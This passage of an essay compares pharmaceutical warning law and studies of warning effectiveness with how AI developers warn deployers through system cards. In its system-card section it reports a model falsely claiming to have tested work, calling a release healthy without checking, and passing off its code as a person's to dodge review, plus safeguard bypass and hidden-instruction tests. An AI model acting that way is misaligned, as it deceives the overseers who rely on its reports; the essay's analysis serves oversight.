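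Levine settled with the clinic and the clinician, then sued Wyeth. There was evidence that the clinician had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. The jury decided that these mistakes did not excuse the company. It awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for the settlement.

Wyeth appealed, arguing pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. It said it could not have given the warning Vermont law demanded without breaking the FDA's rules. The justices rejected this argument six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times" and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning before the FDA approved the change. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. Wyeth had told the FDA about the first one it learned of, in 1967, and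 had worked with the agency on the label. Stevens wrote that as more cases followed, Wyeth could have analysed them together and issued a stronger warning.

Wyeth also argued that a jury should not overrule an expert agency. This argument has some force, because a jury sees one injured patient, while a regulator must consider everyone the drug helps. However, the lower courts had found no evidence that the FDA or Wyeth gave more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and a drip. The agency had suggested new wording about arteries in 1987, did not reply when Wyeth submitted it in 1988, and told the company in 1996 to keep the old text. Stevens held that a manufacturer in Wyeth's position needs "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. Justice Alito, dissenting, doubted that any stronger warning would have helped Levine, given the clinician's conduct.

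The case also shows why the form of a warning matters. Levine had offered evidence that the label should have ruled out IV push, but the verdict established only that the existing warning was too weak. It left Wyeth to decide how to improve the warning.

### When the manufacturer is not responsible

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide for digestive problems and developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. Generic manufacturers have to copy the brand-name label, so they could not have strengthened the warning on their own. The Court held, five to four, that federal law therefore blocked the women's claims.

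According to the ABA Journal's *Patients Injured by Generic Drugs Can’t Sue over Labels, Supreme Court Says*, Justice Thomas, who wrote the main opinion, acknowledged that the patients could have sued if they had taken the brand-name version. He conceded that this difference "makes little sense" from their point of view. FDA (2013) proposed to let generic manufacturers strengthen their labels temporarily while it reviewed the changes, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

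After *Mensing*, a drug company's liability depends on whether it had the power to change the warning on its own. A company that distributes copies of a published AI model has that power, so it could not use the generic manufacturers' defence.

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning. Hundreds of patients had suffered unusual thigh bone fractures after taking Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck had asked the FDA to approve a warning about "stress fractures", which the agency rejected in 2009. The company said this proved that the FDA would have rejected an adequate warning too. The patients replied that Merck had described the fractures as much less serious than they were.

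Justice Breyer wrote that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The justices sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Merck had met the test. Under this rule, a company cannot avoid liability by giving its regulator an incomplete account of a danger and then relying on the regulator's refusal to approve a warning.

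### What AI developers could borrow

In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld, who is helping to draft the American Law Institute's principles on AI, called drugs the closest comparison in tort law for models that behave probabilistically. He was discussing how to prove causation, but the comparison is also useful for warnings, because developers and drug companies both have to decide what to say when they have only rates and incomplete evidence.

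The easiest rule to borrow is the one that requires a warning on evidence short of proof, although it needs rewording. The main uncertainty with a drug is whether it caused the harm, whereas once a model has genuinely demonstrated a latent capability, the main uncertainty is whether the same thing could happen in customers' products. A developer might therefore warn once it has reasonable evidence that a model can do something dangerous with tools and computing power that deployers or attackers can get.

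Several of the FDA's seven considerations have close equivalents in AI. A success rate that climbs with the token limit resembles a side effect that is more common at larger doses. Removing and then restoring one of the model's tools resembles stopping and restarting a drug. A rival's similar model is like a related drug. The 35% result would easily meet the threshold once the researchers had repeated it. A stranger's email probably wouldn't meet it alone, but might if the rival's model had passed the same test.

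Developers are already free to publish or revise a system card at once, since no US agency has to approve it first. Delay is more likely to come from inside the company, where lawyers and managers may want to approve every word. A developer could copy the drug rule by letting its safety staff issue a warning immediately and having lawyers and managers review it afterwards. *Levine* also suggests that a developer free to correct its card at any time will find it hard to blame anyone else for errors it leaves in place.

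The duty to collect reports would require more change. Geistfeld points out that if a developer only builds the model and other companies deploy it, those companies are the ones able to monitor its use. Drug law partly solves this problem by letting a distributor named on the label meet its own duty to report serious events if it passes them to the manufacturer within five days. AI developers could write a similar duty into their contracts with deployers and resellers. They could also copy the 15-day deadline, which starts when the company receives a report. If the deadline started only after the developer decided what the report meant, the developer could postpone it indefinitely.

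### Where the comparison fails

A drug company can estimate how many people have taken its drug and at what dose, which gives it some idea of how common a side effect is. A developer that sells access to its model can count requests but may not know which ones come from assistants with dangerous tools. Suppose ten of its 20,000 customers report break-ins. The rate is one in 2,000 if all of them have connected such tools, but one in 50 if only 500 have. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not know how many people use the model or how many of them have connected such tools.

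The FDA also holds the trial data and reports that manufacturers submit. It can check a company's conclusions, compare related drugs and order a warning that the company does not want to give. No US agency has that combination of evidence and power over AI models, so outsiders may never learn that a developer has withheld a result. The developer also could not use Merck's defence, because there is no regulator whose refusal it could cite.

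AI developers may also have less time than drug companies to learn from incidents. The FDA first approved injectable Phenergan in 1955, and the 20 amputations accumulated over more than 30 years while the drug stayed the same. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before enough incidents have occurred to reveal a pattern, so it has to rely more on its own tests after release than a drug company does.

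### Off-label prescribing and unplanned uses

The FDA approves a drug for the conditions listed on its label, but doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. If an off-label use is common and carries a significant risk, the FDA can require a warning about it. The label should then also state that the FDA has not approved the use and that it has not been shown to be safe and effective. A manufacturer may therefore have to warn about how doctors use its drug, even if it never intended that use.

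A general model has no list of approved uses. Its developer may forbid some uses but leaves the rest open, so almost every deployer resembles a doctor prescribing a drug off-label. The developer cannot investigate every use, and the FDA's approach suggests concentrating on those that are both common and dangerous. If 3,000 of a developer's 20,000 customers let the model read incoming email, the developer should consider a warning about malicious messages, even if it never planned for that use.

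The comparison with off-label prescribing is weaker for deployers who add tools. A doctor who prescribes off-label gives the same drug to a new kind of patient, whereas a deployer who connects a scaffold changes what the model can do. Drug interactions are a better comparison. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a label to describe significant interactions with other drugs or foods, "either observed or predicted", and to give practical instructions for avoiding or managing them. The warning can cover a whole class of drugs, so the manufacturer does not have to test every product in it. A developer could likewise warn customers not to give a model both access to outside email and the ability to run programs, even if the developer has not tested every scaffold that offers both.

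## Whether warnings change what professionals do

A stronger warning on a drug label protects patients only if doctors then treat them differently. Pharmacies and insurers keep records of what doctors prescribe, so researchers can compare prescribing before and after a warning. Their studies are the best evidence on how professionals respond when a manufacturer or regulator tells them about a new danger. The response is often modest and varies widely between warnings.

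### How much prescribing changes

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or drug families. Some warnings had a large, immediate effect and others had none. When the FDA recommended closer monitoring, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug but increased their monitoring only slightly and briefly.

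Troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could damage the liver, shows how hard it is to get doctors to monitor patients. Letters and label changes called for regular liver tests. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills News, the share of patients tested before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%, but fewer than 5% had all the recommended tests.

*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed published data on British drug warnings, comparing prescribing a year after each warning with the level that the earlier trend predicted. Prescribing fell by an average of 34% when the regulator restricted a drug's use, but by only 11% when it asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk. The method of delivery seemed to matter too. Restrictions announced in a separate letter were followed by a 42% fall, and those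 announced in a regular drug bulletin by a 17% fall.

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, found a much smaller effect than Weatherburn and colleagues did. Across 20 warnings issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, prescribing fell by an average of 5.83%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 11%. They excluded warnings that coincided with other measures to change prescribing. Weatherburn and colleagues relied on warnings that other researchers had already chosen to study, which may have been the more dramatic ones.

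Prescribing can also fall after a warning for unrelated reasons. An earlier study found that American doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, after FDA warnings in 2013 and 2016. Jia, Flory and colleagues (2026), in *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings*, compared prescribing trends for these drugs and another family of antibiotics that had no new warning. They found no detectable difference, and suggest that nationwide programmes to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use explain both trends. Their data did not show which infections the doctors were treating, so the researchers could have missed a shift away from the uses the FDA had warned against.

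The newest review of letters to doctors, *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025), is also discouraging. It covers 103 outcomes, such as prescribing or knowledge of a risk, after 31 European letters. The impact on an outcome was classed as high if at least three quarters of the analyses showed a significant change in the intended direction, and only 30 outcomes met that standard. Letters about deadly risks did no better than letters about lesser ones, although this comparison covered only 22 safety issues.

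### What makes a response more likely

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause life-threatening irregular heartbeats in patients who had certain diseases or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug unsuitable for these patients, added this to the boxed warning and had the manufacturer write to doctors. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) examined the records of about 25,000 users in the year before and 22,000 in the year after, from two private health plans and a state programme for people on low incomes. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by about two percentage points in each, from 26% to 24% in one plan, from 30% to 28% in the other and from 60% to 58% in the state programme.

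*Contraindicated medications dispensed with cisapride* (Weatherby and colleagues, 2001) tracked how often patients collected cisapride at about the same time as a medicine it could interact with. Same-day collections fell by 66% after the 1998 letter, and collections within a few weeks of each other fell less. A narrower letter in 1995 had made no discernible difference. The 1998 letter went to more people and received press coverage, and the campaign also reached the organizations that supply pharmacies with dispensing information. Both medicines usually came from the same pharmacy, so a pharmacist could catch a dangerous pair that the doctor had missed. Smalley and colleagues also counted underlying diseases, which pharmacists would have had more trouble spotting.

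An AI developer could copy the part of the campaign aimed at pharmacies. If a model is dangerous when it can both read outside email and run programs, the developer could warn deployers and also the companies whose software connects models to tools. Those companies could block the combination or ask the deployer to confirm it.

Dusetzina concluded that professionals are more likely to respond when a warning is specific, when it is repeated and when they have an alternative to the drug. The evidence that specific instructions help is suggestive but not firm. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, a Scottish study of two warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia, found much stronger evidence of an effect from the 2004 warning than from the 2009 one. It describes this as consistent with earlier findings that warnings work better when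 they clearly specify what prescribers should do. But the two warnings also reached doctors in different ways, and Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between warnings with and without explicit advice.

Repeating warnings helped to stop doctors prescribing dangerous drug combinations, though often only after more than a year, and did little to increase monitoring. Sometimes a stricter measure is needed. In Tenerife, the use of fast-acting fentanyl changed little in the year after a first alert and fell sharply only when the authorities imposed tighter rules, according to *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*.

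Doctors also respond more readily to warnings when choosing a drug for a new patient than when they would have to change an existing treatment. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric effects of the asthma drug montelukast, although the evidence that the drug caused them was mixed. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which patients started the drug fell by nearly 30%, while the share of patients taking it fell by only about 5% over two years. The warning coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the use of comparable asthma drugs kept rising.

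If deployers behave like these doctors, the technicians in the invented hospital case are more likely to heed a warning that arrives before they let the assistant run programs than one that would require them to remove a tool the staff already rely on. A warning could also describe a safer way to do the same job.

### The dispute over antidepressants

The most heavily studied and most disputed warning is the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants. In 2004 the agency warned that the drugs increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people under 25. In randomized trials, this risk had been about twice as high among children and adolescents taking the drugs as among those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, as *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* notes.

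The FDA put black-box warnings on antidepressants mainly to get doctors to monitor young patients more closely. *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* (Halsey, 2024) reports on a systematic review, which found that after the warnings, doctors diagnosed and treated depression in young people less often, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicides increased. Stephen Soumerai, the review's first author, concluded that continuing to use the warnings may do more harm than good. The review found only one study of whether doctors monitored patients more closely, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so there is little evidence on whether they did.

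Critics of this conclusion object to the type of evidence behind it. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, argue that opponents of the warning cited several ecological studies misleadingly. Ecological studies compare trends across whole populations, so they can show that suicides rose as prescriptions fell, but not whether the young people who died had gone without treatment because of the warning.

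*Duty to Warn: Antidepressant Black Box Suicidality Warning Is Empirically Justified* (Spielmans et al., 2020) argues that the FDA's 2004 warning worked as intended. In the studies it cites, doctors prescribed antidepressants more cautiously, young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy, and antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. That return makes it harder to blame the warning for any lasting rise in suicides. But prescribing had been growing before 2004, so a return to the old level could still leave fewer young people treated than without the warning.

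News coverage makes a warning's own effect harder to isolate. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that changes in antidepressant use in the Netherlands and the UK coincided with intense coverage and were temporary. Overall use doubled between 2000 and 2010.

The dispute continued in October 2026. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) concluded from studies that followed individual patients that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger people. The same month, Britain's medicines regulator announced new and updated safety information for patients taking antidepressants (MHRA, 2026). These positions are compatible, because a drug could increase suicidal thoughts in some young people without increasing deaths.

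Other warnings may also have unintended effects, but researchers seldom look for them. Goedecke and colleagues (2018) reviewed 153 studies of measures to make medicines safer and found that few examined unintended consequences. One exception concerns varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. After FDA warnings, its use fell by 38% in the US health programme for people on low incomes, and *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* suggests that lower prescribing may have harmed public health. Weatherburn and colleagues found that the health problems British regulators were trying to prevent fell by 10% on average, while unintended ones rose by 7%, though these averages are based on only seven outcomes.

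A deployer could overreact in the same way. The hospital group might abandon a useful assistant after reading the 35% figure, or switch to a rival's model that is just as good at hacking but less tested.

### Too many warnings

Drug labels have become so long that doctors may struggle to find the important warnings. Psychiatric News reports that Jon Duke and colleagues (2011) used software to count the side effects on 5,602 American labels. The median label listed 49, the average was 69.8 and the longest listed 525. The FDA issued guidance in 2006 to discourage exhaustive lists, but the researchers saw no sign that it had worked. Newer and more commonly dispensed drugs had longer lists.

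Duke and colleagues measured the length of the labels but did not test whether it caused doctors to miss a serious danger. Two pharmacists who commented on the study, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, called for labels to rank side effects by importance, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy. An AI developer could likewise put a newly discovered capability at the top of its notice and leave minor changes for a routine bulletin.

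Lack of time also limits what doctors do with warnings. Ryan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) surveyed 277 family doctors and 219 pharmacists in Ireland for *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*. Among the doctors who said they had received safety letters and acted on them, only 17% had acted on every one, compared with 42% of the pharmacists. More than a third of the doctors named lack of time as the main obstacle, and some complained of too many letters or irrelevant ones. Only 6% of the doctors invited replied, and they probably take more interest in such letters than most doctors do.

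In the same survey, 93% of the doctors wanted alerts in their patients' electronic records when prescribing. A developer could similarly show a warning when a customer switches on a risky tool. This would reach the right person at the right time, but people can learn to click past alerts, and the survey did not test whether doctors would follow them.

### When a suspicion deserves a warning

Drug labels must warn once there is "reasonable evidence" of a link, a standard that sets no minimum probability. A developer can get closer to a number by comparing what a warning would prevent with what it would cost. It should warn if:

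*p* × *H* × *r* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the capability is real, *H* is the expected harm if it is real and nobody is told, and *r* is the share of that harm a warning would prevent. On the other side, *c* is the cost of sending the warning and acting on it, and *d* is the harm done by making customers less attentive to later warnings.

The earlier arithmetic for the hospital's developer favoured warning its 20,000 customers even on a one-in-ten suspicion. But it counted only attacks that a warning would have prevented, and only the $100,000 cost of writing and sending the notice. Suppose instead that the $20 million in losses is the total if nobody is told, and that a warning prevents only part of it. Suppose also that the average customer spends $40 of staff time reading the notice and checking its settings, which adds $800,000. Finally, suppose that later warnings would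 prevent $5 million in losses if customers paid full attention, but that this notice makes customers less attentive, so those warnings prevent 2% less, or $100,000. The total cost of the warning is then $1 million.

Nobody knows *r* for AI, so the table uses three values from the drug studies: 34% for restrictions and 11% for "be aware" messages, both from Weatherburn and colleagues, and an average of about 6% from Morrow and colleagues. These figures measure changes in prescribing, which is only a rough guide to harm prevented. Some courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which implies a much higher *r*.

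| Share of harm prevented (*r*) | Saving if confirmed (*p* = 1) | Saving if suspected (*p* = 0.1) | Lowest *p* that justifies the $1 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | $6.8 million | $680,000 | 15% |
| 11% | $2.2 million | $220,000 | 45% |
| 6% | $1.2 million | $120,000 | 83% |

With these numbers, the developer should warn about the confirmed result in every row, but not yet about the suspicion in any row. The last column shows the value of a clear instruction. If a specific notice prevents 34% of the harm and a vague one prevents 11%, the developer can justify the specific notice on much weaker evidence than the vague one.

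The answer depends most on *H*, because it is the hardest term to estimate and could be wrong by the largest factor. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the suspected capability is real, and the developer uses the best notice, it should warn once expected losses pass about $29 million. Three attacks among 20,000 customers would pass that threshold but two would not, and nobody could predict so small a difference. If the capability could help someone kill thousands of people, *H* would be so large that even a very weak suspicion might justify a warning.

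By comparison, *d* hardly affects whether a single notice is worth sending. The specific warning about the confirmed result would be worth sending unless *d* exceeded $5.9 million, and a warning about the suspicion would fail the test even if *d* were zero. The value of *d* matters more to a developer that sends dozens of notices a year, since each one makes the next less effective.

Overreaction can matter more than lost attention. If one customer in 100 gave up an assistant worth $10,000 to it, *c* would rise by $2 million, bringing the total cost to $3 million. The specific notice about the confirmed result would still be worth sending because it saves $6.8 million, but the vague one would not because it saves only $2.2 million.

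The developer can also test before it decides. Sending the best notice immediately on the one-in-ten suspicion would lose $320,000 on average ($680,000 minus $1 million). Suppose a week of testing costs $50,000 and settles whether the capability is real. The developer then has a one-in-ten chance of sending a notice worth a net $5.8 million, so testing is worth about $530,000 on average. If the losses are spread evenly over a year, a week's delay reduces this by only about $13,000. The delay would cost far more if attackers were already using the capability, and a negative test could not fully rule the capability out.

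A developer that warns on a suspicion should tell customers if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Drug regulators sometimes withdraw warnings too. In January 2026, the FDA requested the removal of a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from GLP-1 drugs, a family of medicines for diabetes and weight loss (*Drug Safety Communications*).

Testing can narrow the estimate of *p*, but nobody has measured *H*, *r* or *d* for warnings about AI capabilities, and the customers' share of *c* is also a guess. A developer that sells access to its model could start by measuring *r*. Requests to the model often list the tools it may use, so the developer could count how many customers disconnect a risky tool after a notice. It could also send a specific notice to half its customers and a general one to the rest, then send everyone the version that worked better.

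## What system cards tell a deployer

When a developer finds a new capability in a released model, it has usually already published the model's system card. In the invented hospital case, the card contains the outdated 4% figure, so the developer could warn customers by correcting that figure. This works only if customers read the card and notice the change.

### From two pages to 319

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted to let people compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, by showing how well each one worked for different groups. The paper includes example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) puts the intended length of a card at a page or two.

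*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the proposal had nine sections. They covered basic details such as the version and contact information, intended uses, groups and conditions likely to affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

This format suits a model that does one thing. The makers of a smile detector can describe its intended uses in a few lines, but nobody can do that for a general model. Developers of general models now devote most of a card to test results. They also describe the safeguards around the model, as OpenAI did in its 2023 system card for GPT-4. In many cards, developers now report whether the model has reached any danger threshold in their safety policy.

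The leading developers' system cards cover similar topics in different orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with training data and harmful requests, then covers attempts to bypass the safeguards, medical answers and invented facts. Later chapters cover whether the model obeys restrictions, whether people can monitor its reasoning, and how dangerous its capabilities are.

### Reading a card for the hospital group

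Suppose the hospital group had built its assistant on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. (The 4% and 35% figures do not describe this model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the related model Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. At two minutes a page, one of the hospital's engineers would need more than ten hours to read it.

| Part of the card | Approximate pages | What the engineer could use |
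|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Examples of the model claiming to have done checks it had not done |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | How much better the model hacks without its safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 18 | How it responds to people talking about suicide or eating disorders |
| Safety when using tools | 11 | How well it resists instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 119 | How often it acts recklessly or misleads users |
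| Model welfare (whether it might have interests of its own) | 34 | Very little |
| Capabilities | 56 | Two pages of healthcare results |

The engineer would discover that Fable 5 would not always answer the hospital's questions. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of trusted partners. To make Fable 5 safe enough for general sale, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect requests about topics such as hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Hospital staff routinely ask about biology, so the engineer would need to test how often their questions trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless uses.

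The classifiers also matter for the hospital's security. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing working attacks on software, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers diverted the requests. Anthropic considers these safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. An attacker who got past them could use the hospital's assistant to hack as well as Mythos 5 can. Anthropic published results with and without the safeguards, so the engineer can see how much they reduce this ability.

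According to the executive summary, the new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones had. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service. This should worry a hospital that buys access through the API, because the hospital writes its own instructions and may have to write a similar fix.

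Some of the most useful evidence is in the chapter on catastrophic risks, under AI research, where a hospital engineer might not think to look. There, Anthropic describes five of the model's failures to show that it could not yet match the company's human researchers. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In others, it claimed to have tested work that it had not tested, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anyone about to let the assistant run programs on the hospital's network should read these examples.

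The hospital's assistant may also read letters and emails from outside, which could contain hidden instructions. On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, Mythos 5 resisted such instructions better than any model before it. Anthropic also tested the model in coding, computer use and web browsing against attackers who adapted their methods. None of these tests is quite the same as reading a hospital's inbox, so the engineer would still have to test the model with the hospital's own documents and tools.

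Anthropic says it tested the final version of the model unless it notes otherwise, and it identifies whether each result belongs to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its figures for competitors' models generally come from the competitors themselves or from public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ. This matters if the hospital wants to compare Fable 5 with GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, because scores on that benchmark rose sharply when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers.

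The system card's table of contents lists no chapter on intended uses, although Mitchell and colleagues gave that subject its own section. Anthropic explains prohibited uses and its requirements for high-risk uses in a separate policy. A hospital would also have to find out how long Anthropic keeps the hospital's data. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog review of the card, that the period is 30 days, which might rule the model out for patient records.

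### How a reader would learn of a change

Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card twice within 16 days of publishing it, and listed the changes at the front. On June 11 it updated its description of a safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems, and corrected charts in which it had confused Mythos 5 with Fable 5. On June 25 it changed its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the relevant chapter.

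Two of the corrections concerned test conditions. Anthropic had given the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. For another benchmark, it had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests. None of the listed changes reported a capability discovered after release.

A customer could easily miss such revisions. The list of changes links to a post on the social network X, which a hospital's engineers may not follow. An earlier copy of the card, which Anthropic posted at a different web address, lacks the June 25 corrections. Anyone relying on that copy would think the alignment risk had been "low" in June, and so would have seen no change in September, when Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1.

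Developers often correct system cards soon after publishing them. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview after one day, partly to remove a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That caveat would have been useful to the hospital, whose setting no developer has tested.

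Keeping up with a whole family of models is harder. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. In October it added *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two other models, and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. In November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with the change log on a separate web page. A company that used all of these models would have had to check four documents within three months, plus any revisions.

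If the developer in the hospital case changed 4% to 35% in a 300-page card and added a line to the change log, it would correct the card but might not warn anyone. It could solve most of this problem by also emailing the changed passage to its customers.

### Whether outsiders can judge the tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests for chemical and biological dangers, because developers often left out information that outsiders need to judge those tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist before they publish a system card, and outsiders can use it to assess the published card.

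*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on detail about elicitation conditions. Without that detail, deployers cannot tell how far their own tools and computing budget might raise a score.

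The developers wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison does not show that they ignored it. It also does not show how well the much longer cards of 2026 would meet the standard. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it would not apply to the hospital's hacking result, although a developer could adapt many of the criteria.

A developer can report a test in detail and still not explain how it used the result. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, describes an exercise where teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task could not be done in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model.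 Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that readers could not tell how high a result would have to be to cross that threshold.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two years are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added questions and scored some companies for the first time. It found that companies usually disclose some tests of capabilities and risks, but too little about their methods for others to reproduce the results. They were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has, and many latent capabilities would first appear during that use.

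Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The Index suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, publishing rankings may raise the worst cards to an average standard without making the average card good enough for a hospital.

Some models have had no card at release, or none at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a version sold under nearly the same name. A deployer who assumed that the card covered both might apply its test results to Pro, even though nobody had reported running those tests on Pro.

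### Whether deployers use them

In the largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, which had a moderate effect on downloads.

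That experiment suggests that documentation affects which models people choose, but a download does not show that anyone read the card or used the model more safely. Most of the models were also much smaller than today's leading ones and had much shorter cards, so the result may not apply to a 319-page document about a model that customers can pay to use but not download.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* compared published cards with the original proposal and found a large gap. It also introduced a tool that nudges data scientists to complete the neglected sections, and a laboratory study found that the tool helped. Better cards would presumably help readers too, but the paper studied people who write cards and did not test the effect on readers.

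None of this research included direct observation of deployers reading a system card and deciding what to build. It also didn't measure whether reading one led a company to choose a different model, withhold a tool or add a safeguard. Researchers could test this by giving some engineers the full card and others a two-page extract, then asking both groups whether they would let the model run programs on a hospital's network. Until someone runs such a test, claims that deployers rely on cards or ignore them are mostly guesses.

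Many deployers probably do not read system cards. Most small firms cannot spend ten hours on each new model, and much of what they would read concerns catastrophes or the developer's own research. Even specialists skip parts. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, concentrates on what is new in each. Doctors face a similar problem with letters about drug risks, although those letters are far shorter.

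OpenAI published a safety overview alongside the full GPT-6 Astra card, and this shorter document might reach more deployers. The overview reports, for instance, that the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks for help with fraud or a violent attack. That comparison could help a customer choose between the two models, but it wouldn't help the hospital's engineer decide which tools to connect.

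System cards can protect even deployers who never read them. Journalists, academics and rival companies read them, and some point out problems that a busy customer would have missed. A card also records what a developer knew and when, and that record may become evidence in court. A developer that expects to publish its test results has a reason to run the tests carefully and invite outsiders to take part.

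Outside testing before release can improve a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the organization received early access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, tested with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test. Variants with all the safeguards meant for the public version had refused these requests throughout.

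SecureBio's work shows the value of outside testing more than the value of system cards, since OpenAI could have fixed the model without publishing anything. Publication did let others learn that the weakness had existed. SecureBio's account appeared on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release, so the first customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read it.

### How far outsiders can correct a developer

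Outsiders who can point out errors in what a developer publishes often cannot tell what it has left out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much outside scrutiny depends on access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is separate from its system cards, sets out the company's case about catastrophic risks from its models, including some it had not released. One limitation it lists is that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

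In a May review of an earlier report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of models automating research. METR then prepared an updated review that took planned changes into account, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. An outsider with enough expertise can therefore get a developer to improve a published argument, though in this case it took months.

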